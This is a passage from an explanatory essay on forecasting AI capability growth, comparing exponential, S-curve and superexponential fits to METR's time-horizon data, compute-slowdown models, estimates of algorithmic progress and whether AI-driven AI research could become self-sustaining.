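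Another result in the same comparison shows how much the fitting method matters. Ge and colleagues also tried their two-part model with exponentials in place of S-curves, and its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's single exponential. This version can match a single exponential almost exactly if the contribution of reasoning is set close to zero, so it could hardly have done worse if both models had been fitted to minimise the same error. But Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part model to the success and failure of individual attempts. They acknowledge that these comparisons are not fair and say their goal was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

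### What later models did to the fitted curve

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the turning point. METR's horizon for o3, which OpenAI released seven weeks before the turning point, was 110 minutes, so the ceiling has to be roughly four hours. Before the paper came out, METR had published a higher estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. The 95 percent interval for that estimate was wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

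Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours. By then METR had changed its tasks, which raised its estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 percent and for GPT-5 by 55 percent. The S-curve's ceiling might therefore be four and a half to six hours on the new tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is at least twice that, and almost all of the estimate's wide interval is above the ceiling. The single S-curve with a turning point in June 2025 was almost certainly wrong.

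In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts this failure first in a list of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would stall, but it didn't. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but says it needn't end when someone happens to analyse it.

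His list contains only failures, so it can't show how often such forecasts are right. He also describes a case that fits Ge and colleagues' account rather well. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and the record still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation.

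The two-part model has fared better than the single S-curve, mainly because it predicted a later plateau. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then level off. By then METR was struggling to measure the best models. METR's November update reported continued exponential growth in some abilities. This counts against a plateau, but a few months of data on those abilities can't settle whether there will be one.

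The remaining part of the argument is that a smooth line can hide several separate improvements, each of which will run out. Anyone who extends the line is therefore predicting that developers will find the next improvement before the current one runs out. Moss's S-curve supports the weaker claim that the data are consistent with a later plateau. Neither analysis can show when a plateau would come.

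### The argument for shrinking doubling times

The AI Futures Project thinks the curve is more likely to bend upward. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027* and predicts, among other things, when there could be an "automated coder", an AI system able to replace a company's entire coding staff. The model starts from METR's trend and changes it in three ways. Growth slows if compute or research staff become harder to add, and speeds up as AI takes over more of AI research. Separately, each doubling of the horizon can take less effort than the one before.

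The Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) defends this last assumption, that growth is superexponential. If an AI system eventually does better than people at software tasks of every length, its success rate doesn't fall below 80 percent at any length, so its 80 percent horizon is infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point beforehand. METR's original paper made the same observation about general intelligence.

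The argument depends on measuring tasks by how long people take to do them. Someone who thinks of a horizon as the number of steps in a task will object that every system, however good, will fail at some task. The Project replies that an infinite horizon in its sense requires only that an AI system can do everything people can do, at a similar speed and cost. The Project still allows for a third possibility, in which success falls below 80 percent on extremely long tasks and the horizon is huge but finite.

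Its other argument is that longer tasks require different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from a thousand years to two thousand mostly takes planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A system uses these skills repeatedly within a long project, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once. The Project therefore expects later doublings to come more easily.

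Both arguments are plausible, but they leave open when the bend should start. The Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, although it expects the acceleration earlier. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, would expect the acceleration to become substantial once horizons reach weeks or months. METR had no reliable measurements at those lengths when he wrote, so the past trend can't confirm or refute this.

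### One number that moves the date by two decades

The model expresses the bend with a single number, *d*, which it calls the doubling difficulty growth factor. If the first doubling takes a time *t*₁, the second takes *d* × *t*₁, the third *d*² × *t*₁, and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is

*t*₁ × (1 − *d*^*n*) / (1 − *d*)

When *d* is 1, *n* doublings take *n* × *t*₁ and growth is exponential. When *d* is below 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, *t*₁ / (1 − *d*). The original model behind *AI 2027* gave 45 percent weight to a version with *d* = 0.9, and its median for the first doubling was 4.5 months. Those values alone would make the horizon infinite after 45 months.

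The newer model uses a median of 0.92 for *d*. The Project had also raised its median for the current doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months. If the next doubling takes 5.5 months and effective compute grows steadily, the formula gives these times from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon:

| *d* | To one month | To 125 years | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 3.1 years |
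| 0.92 | 2.0 years | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.00 | 2.3 years | 7.1 years | Never |
| 1.08 | 2.7 years | 13.2 years | Never |

Over five doublings, setting *d* to 0.92 or to 1 gives dates four months apart. METR's intervals for a single model can span more than three doublings, so even after two more years of measurements a forecaster might not be able to tell which value is right. By a horizon of 125 years, the dates are almost three years apart. The full model includes other feedback, which widens the gap. METR reports that changing *d* can move its date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on what the value should be.

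Lifland tried to estimate *d* by judging, from his own experience of programming, how much harder some doublings are than others. He made these judgments without knowing what they would imply. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a *d* of about 0.93. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 0.7, which would make the horizon infinite within a year and a half if it applied from the start. The Project settled on 0.92 partly because 0.7 fit past data poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. Lifland calls his estimates weak evidence, but says there is little other evidence.

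Moss's reanalysis supports the same conclusion. Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the estimate of that date barely moved from Moss's starting assumption because METR's data contained almost no information about it.

The rapid progress of early 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Cotra notes that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. But an exponential with METR's faster doubling time of 89 days would have raised the horizon from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to about 9 hours in the ten weeks between the two releases. Given the width of METR's interval, a constant fast rate explains the result well enough.

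### Titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a critique of the original *AI 2027* model. He argued that the superexponential curve had little theoretical or empirical support, and that people shouldn't base important decisions on a model that lacks both. He showed that many curves fit METR's data but give very different forecasts. He also ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that its superexponential version matched the earlier horizons poorly.

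One of his objections is that the formula for the time to an infinite horizon, *t*₁ / (1 − *d*), doesn't include the current horizon. A system that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of human work would therefore reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes.

The Project replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, a much weaker system should start on an earlier, slower part of the curve. This answers the objection logically, but the forecaster then has to know how doubling times change with the horizon, which nobody has measured beyond the first dozen or so doublings.

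In its response, the Project blamed the result of the backward test on a bug in its code. Once the bug was fixed, the superexponential version matched the past much better and the exponential version matched it worse. The Project admits that it was lucky, since it hadn't run this test before publishing. It also says that such tests should not constrain the model strongly, because the data are few and noisy and trends can change. This is reasonable, but for the same reasons the improved match gives little support to the superexponential curve. The Project says it relies mainly on its theoretical arguments.

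Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of reaching that target by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. A superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding target than the automated coder. The Project accepted that its original case for superexponential growth was underdeveloped, but concluded that it should have given such growth more weight than 45 percent.

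The Project argues that people can't make decisions without relying on some view of the future. Someone who enrols in law school is implicitly betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless, and the Project thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. Titotal advised preferring plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The Project agrees, but thinks such plans must allow for AI arriving soon. The two sides disagree less about what to do than about how much confidence a detailed model deserves.

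### How much of the early date depends on the bend

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on the model, checked what happens without the superexponential assumption. Using an exponential and leaving his other settings unchanged delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the date became 2030. A forecaster who rejects the superexponential assumption can therefore still get an early date by assuming the faster recent trend will last.

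Thomas Kwa went further in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He thought that the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine *d*, so he left it out. His model has 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, so the share approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. The median simulation still reaches 99 percent in 2032.

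This suggests that an early date does not depend on a superexponential horizon. But Kwa's model also depends on a curve whose shape nobody knows well. He assumes that AI research methods must become between 4.5 and 67 times more efficient to raise the automated share from 50 to 73 percent. This range and the rate at which further improvements become harder to find are the two inputs that affect his dates most. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, describes most of his inputs as educated guesses, and doesn't think it can be tested on earlier years, when AI did very little of the research.

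### How long an unexplained trend should last

If the data don't determine the curve's shape and theoretical arguments don't establish when the trend will end, a forecaster might want a default. Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a trend nobody understands should be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He thinks anyone who predicts an earlier end should either offer a model of what drives AI progress or explain why this default doesn't apply.

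The rule assumes that people are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it is *T* years old. It will last at least *x* more years only if the part already over is no more than *T* / (*T* + *x*) of the whole. At a random moment, the probability of this is

*T* / (*T* + *x*)

When *x* equals *T*, the probability is one half, so the median trend lasts as long again as it already has. The average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is therefore 7/9, or 78 percent, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22 percent, the figure Alexander gives.

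The answer depends heavily on the starting date. METR's doubling time shortened around 2024, and a forecaster who wants to extend the faster trend has to count from then:

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of ending within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 36% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 67% |

The faster trend is less likely to last, but it would also reach any given horizon sooner. The rule gives this two-year-old trend a 62 percent chance of lasting the 14 months it would take to get from Claude Opus 4.5 to a one-month horizon. The slower, seven-year-old trend would take almost 32 months and has a 72 percent chance of lasting that long. For a 125-year horizon, the chances fall to 35 and 46 percent. So even under Alexander's default, either trend is more likely than not to change before reaching it.

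The change could also be a speedup, because Lindy's law concerns how long a trend keeps its shape, not what replaces it. Under this law, the five-year-old trend had a 29 percent chance at the start of 2024 of ending within two years. It did end, and growth became faster. The 22 percent is therefore the chance of a change in either direction, and the chance of a plateau within two years must be lower. By the same reasoning, anyone who predicts that doubling times are about to change, whether by shrinking or growing, needs an argument.

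The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People started paying attention to METR's trend because AI systems had already become impressive, and forecasters tend to study trends that are still going strong. Alexander treats the rule as a fallback for people who know nothing about what causes a trend. He says it is better to understand the process, as epidemiologists do when they predict when an outbreak will peak from how fast it spreads and how many people can still catch it.

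The AI Futures Project defends its own extrapolation with the same rule of thumb. It considers METR's trend a reasonable guide for at least the next few years but says it "wouldn't dream of confidently extrapolating" the trend for thirty years. Some of its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, but it acknowledges that the model becomes more likely to diverge from reality the further they go.

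## What drives the trend, and what happens if compute slows

If one of the causes of METR's trend slows, the accuracy of a forecast that extends the trend depends on how much that cause contributed and whether the other causes rely on it. Compute growth is the most likely to slow, given the limits on money and construction time described earlier.

### A model that ties time horizons to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start by assuming that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

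*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Measure growth in doublings per year. If each doubling of effective compute brings γ doublings of the horizon, then

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

The next step is to explain the growth of *A*. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute of their own, *E*. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

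yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This rate stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that

growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total compute for research and development, both grow at the same rate as that total, and the equations combine into one:

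growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. A slowdown leaves developers with less compute for training and also less for the experiments that would have made training more efficient.

This works as a forecast only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it stayed constant from 2019 to 2025, because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates over that period. They reconstructed OpenAI's research compute for 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as METR's time horizon.

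They also looked for a constant γ within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share a training method but differ in compute, so plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute almost triples the horizon.

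The points level off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which uses the extra compute inefficiently. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with Hoffmann's loss formula, the fit improved to 95 percent. Still, they inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. They describe the evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

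The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, as reported by The Information. In that projection, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then grows more slowly. As a result, a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80 percent because that standard takes longer to reach, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

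The delays are longer if the levelling-off in the data is real. In a version of the model where extra compute gradually becomes less effective, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

### What the model assumes about algorithms

The boldest assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, which rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed it up without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested a case in which human researchers also contribute and their number keeps growing as before. In that case, halving the growth of compute reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, so leaving out human researchers doesn't change the result much.

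The predicted slowdown depends far more on whether algorithmic progress needs additional compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this model's estimates to attribute 46 percent of horizon growth to algorithms and 54 percent to training compute. If algorithms improved at the same pace regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would slow horizon growth by only 27 percent. The rest of the predicted slowdown comes from the assumption that running fewer experiments slows the discovery of better algorithms.

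The faster trend since 2024 is harder to fit into the model. With METR's 89-day doubling time, the horizon grows 17-fold a year. If compute and horizons still grew at about the same rate, OpenAI's compute would also have grown 17-fold a year, but it took two years to grow that much, from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. Even the slower trend since 2023, 6.9-fold a year, is well above the roughly fourfold annual growth in OpenAI's compute.

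These compute figures include the chips that serve OpenAI's customers, so compute for research alone could have grown faster. But to match the 89-day trend, research's share would have had to rise about 17-fold in two years. An Epoch AI analysis found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 already went to research, so that share had little room to grow.

Compute growth therefore did not rise in proportion, so something else must have made horizons grow faster. Developers may have found better methods, which the model includes only as a result of more experiments, or the same increase in compute may now produce a larger gain in horizon. From 2024 to 2025, the horizon doubled about twice for each doubling of OpenAI's compute, compared with once before.

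The delay a slowdown would cause depends on which growth rate is used. Suppose compute growth had halved just after Claude Opus 4.5 and the growth of time horizons had slowed in proportion. At METR's long-run rate, the wait for a one-month horizon would have increased from 32 to 63 months. At the faster rate, it would have increased from 14 to 29 months, which is still shorter than the 32 months at the long-run rate without a slowdown.

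### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they measure how much AI has improved, subtract the improvement that extra compute should have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, and in both cases any error in the amount subtracted causes an error in the estimate.

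Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, use the formula

ability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

They estimate *k*, the benefit of extra compute, by comparing models of different sizes from the same family. They then apply *k* to all the leading models to estimate how fast *b* has risen. In their units, *k* averages 0.168 over three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, and *b* rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

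Because *k* is in an exponent, small differences in it change the estimate a lot. Ho and colleagues get a fourfold yearly improvement using only the LLaMA 2 models, but a twentyfold one using only LLaMA 3.1, where extra compute appears to help less. With all the uncertainty included, the annual gain could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weak evidence for a single underlying rate, because one is based on the training compute of old language models, another on prices charged for open models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

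Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on what researchers hold fixed and which improvements they count. Ho, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the pre-training compute needed to predict text equally well fell about threefold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, keeps the amount of data and the size of the model fixed, which excludes gains from choosing either of them better, and gets only 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses a broader definition that also includes post-training, and puts the combined gain at about tenfold a year.

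The highest estimate concerns how quickly other developers can catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them for each level. On these lines, the compute required falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

This rate probably overstates how fast the best models improve. A developer catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, and the compute used to build that model isn't counted. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way for that reason. The sample is also small and omits proprietary models whose compute is unknown. In comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, its author accepts that the omission is a weakness but expects it to make the estimate too low.

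| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold |
| Ho | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training for a given time horizon | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training for a given benchmark ability | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | All improvements together | About 10-fold |
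| MIRI | Catching up with an earlier model | 16- to 60-fold |

Past improvement in ability is the same whichever estimate of algorithmic progress is right, so giving more credit to algorithms leaves less for compute. A higher estimate therefore does not by itself mean that AI will improve faster. The division matters only when algorithms and compute no longer grow together. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that if training compute stopped growing, algorithms alone would still add around 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, even that yearly gain would shrink over time if compute for experiments also stopped growing, because each new idea would be harder to find with the same number of experiments.

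### Gains that appear only at large scale

Multiplying yearly efficiency gains over many years assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rebuilding older language models and adding or removing the main inventions from 2012 to 2023. Ho's 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over those years. In small models, the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and they estimate that others described in the literature add less than another factor of ten.

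The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of the tested improvements gives a 21.7-fold efficiency gain over an older design, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times more efficient. Someone who combines published efficiency gains can therefore count part of the same gain several times.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes that help more as models get larger. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs, the standard language models of the mid-2010s, to transformers. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves for both architectures and attribute 88 percent of the gains they can explain, measured in logarithms, to this switch and to Hoffmann's better balance between model size and data.

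This makes the yearly rate depend on the point of comparison. If nobody invented anything after the transformer and developers just trained larger ones every year, efficiency would keep improving relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but it would not improve relative to last year's transformer. A forecaster who measured progress against the LSTM and assumed it would continue without more compute would predict gains that would not occur.

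The objection also relies on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extended their curves to the compute levels of 2023. Even then, they could explain only a 3,360-fold improvement out of the 22,000-fold total. Their experiments concentrated on architecture, and they left out gains from better data because they considered the published estimates too uncertain. Some researchers think better data accounts for most algorithmic progress.

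*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of this dependence on scale, in which better algorithms help fully until they outgrow the available compute, and then don't help at all until compute catches up. But it also suggests that algorithms may work best at large scale simply because developers have had ever more compute and looked for methods to use it. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount of compute, though we can't tell from past inventions how many of those there are to find.

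### Reinforcement learning and more compute at run time

Developers have also changed how they turn compute into ability. Since o1's release in late 2024, they have relied much more on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer before answering. Ho and colleagues find that progress on their scale became 1.95 times faster around April 2024, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The April date is slightly too early for reasoning models to be the whole explanation, but it is also uncertain. Their method also detected a speedup in 38 percent of simulated datasets that had none.

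Toby Ord, whose scaling paradox came up earlier, argues in later essays that these gains take a lot of compute and that developers can't repeat them for long. In pre-training, a model learns something from every word of text. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of words attempting a problem and learn little more than whether its answer was right. Ord infers from charts OpenAI published with o1 that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning improves a model as much as 100 times more compute at run time.

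Developers could accept such a poor return on compute at first because post-training used only about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. Suppose a model uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and one for post-training. Multiplying post-training by ten raises the total from 101 to 110 units, or 9 percent. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, still less than double. The one after that raises it to 1,100, more than five times as much. The first two increases could therefore produce a burst of progress that a third could match only with several times as much total compute.

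Run-time compute adds to the cost of every answer, so a model that reasons ten times longer costs about ten times more to use. If part of the increase in time horizons came from longer reasoning, extending the trend also means assuming that customers will pay for ever longer reasoning.

Epoch AI accepts much of the arithmetic but is less pessimistic about the consequences, because it expects training and inference to keep growing together. Tadepalli also cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of a fixed level of ability fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level.

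Much of that decline comes from cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites another estimate that excludes hardware gains and covers only open models, where competition keeps prices closer to costs. By that estimate, better algorithms cut costs roughly threefold each year. At that rate, in about two years, an answer that needs ten times as much compute as an ordinary one would cost no more than an ordinary answer does today.

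This answers Ord's worry about cost for abilities that already exist, but it doesn't show that developers can keep extending the frontier the same way, since each new advance would start out expensive again. Outsiders also can't calculate the benefit of more reinforcement learning because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, companies have published very little about how it scales. If the cheap part of the increase is over, the 89-day doubling time is a poor guide to the next five years, and growth should fall back towards the pace of compute. METR still found exponential growth in some abilities in November 2026, two years after o1, so any such limit had not yet ended the trend.

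### AI that does AI research

AI systems might make up for a shortage of compute. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find still better algorithms. AI companies already use their models this way. Forecasts depend on whether the effect grows or shrinks with each round of improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues call the loop self-sustaining if progress would speed up even with no growth in compute or human staff. In their simplest version, this requires

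(return to research) × (effect of ability on research) × (effect of algorithms on ability) > 1

One analysis estimates the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures the effect of algorithms on ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a one-point gain takes about 15 percent more effective compute. For each gain to produce the next, a model that is one point better must therefore make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research output by about 15 percent.

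The actual effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

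An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If all of the benefit had come from the last eight points, the current effect would be 17 percent per point, just above the threshold. But the survey measured people's productivity, and research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. Counting only that third would reduce the 17 percent to about 6 percent.

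The threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Using Epoch AI's figure of tenfold a year instead of threefold doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. This may overstate the drop, because research inputs probably also grew faster during the period the higher figure covers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, a different estimate of algorithmic progress could change the conclusion without any new evidence about how useful AI is to researchers.

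The companies' own figures are inconclusive. OpenAI's 100-fold increase measures how much compute its coding models use, not what they achieve, and it could have started from almost nothing. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The fourfold gain in productivity is the staff's own impression, and technical workers surveyed by METR estimated only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic has also rated how far AI has automated 378 categories of its research work, but according to Tadepalli it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

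Outside evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged code that would take very high effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. In a METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding more. This was a single run on one task, but it suggests agents may use up the easy improvements quickly.

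A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts, especially in work where a computer can check the results.

Tadepalli separates two effects that the simpler calculation combines. AI has to become able to do more kinds of research tasks, and it has to do each task with less compute, because otherwise a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed number of AI researchers. Both measures must more than double for every doubling of past research effort. His central estimate for efficiency is 1.07 doublings, barely enough, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. His estimate for the range of tasks is 3.45, with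 an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both intervals include values below 1, which would not be enough.

Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining loop, because he chose the inputs to span the published estimates rather than to reflect how likely each one is. The result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. A self-sustaining loop occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

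His model leaves out experimental compute, while Whitfill and colleagues make it the only driver of algorithmic progress. In 2025, Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace research compute. They got a value of 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which means extra labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips. The value was about zero when they counted only experiments near the size of the largest models, which means extra labour could not make up for the shortage.

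## How error grows with distance, and how past forecasts did

In May 2026 METR could measure time horizons up to about 16 hours before its results became unreliable. From there, a working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away. A horizon of 125 working years, which the AI Futures Project links to the full automation of coding, comes to about 250,000 hours and is about 14 doublings away. METR's three doubling times, each fitted to a different period, give these waits:

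| Doubling time | To one month | To 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 131 days | 1.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 196 days | 1.8 years | 7.5 years |

The same uncertainty about the slope changes the first date by one year and the second by four. This assumes that one of the three rates is correct and will stay correct, but real trends also vary over time.

### How fast errors grew for 53 other technologies

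The record of AI time horizons is too short to test a forecasting method over decades, but many other technologies have long price records. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses such records to measure how quickly the errors of a simple extrapolation grow.

They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random surprise. The surprises don't cancel out, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. To make a forecast, they average the last *m* yearly changes and extend that average τ years ahead. The variance of the error (its expected square) is then

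error variance = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly surprise. The first term, τ, comes from surprises that accumulate after the forecast. The second, τ²/*m*, comes from having estimated the slope from only *m* changes, so that any mistake in it repeats every year. The two terms are equal when τ = *m*, which means that a forecaster who looks as far ahead as the data go back gets half of the error variance from the slope. Further out, the slope dominates and the typical error grows almost in proportion to distance.

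Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, Japanese beer and dozens of industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible past year, they fitted the trend to the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every distance. This was probably because a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. They also found some evidence that progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than forecast.

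These results are fairly encouraging for people who extrapolate, because a crude method worked for very different products and its errors were predictable. But Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using their full price histories, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen, and this excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose. They also studied costs, while forecasts of compute predict an amount, and they warn that the amount produced seems more likely than costs to depart from exponential growth.

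Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. For the five fastest (DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes), a year's improvement typically differed from the average by 50 to 100 percent of that average. If METR's seven-year trend fluctuated as much relative to its speed, then at the 196-day rate the forecast for a one-month horizon would typically be off by one to two years, and the forecast for a 125-year horizon by roughly three to five and a half. This is only an analogy, since a time horizon isn't a price. METR's 95 percent interval for its original doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives a narrower range of 6.3 to 9.2 years for the 14 doublings. That interval includes uncertainty about the slope, but METR's straight-line fit treats each deviation from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond got more accurate forecasts by treating deviations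 as permanent.

In their backtest, Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate as they used more years of data, up to the 16 years they could test properly. This suggests that a forecaster should start from METR's long-run trend and switch to the faster recent one only for a good reason. A change in how developers train models, such as the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, might be one.

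Agreement between two forecasting methods is weaker evidence than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on the calendar with forecasts based on a product's total output to date. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. AI forecasts based on the calendar and on compute may also fail together, because compute has grown steadily over time.

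### A wrong slope, a wrong curve or a new regime

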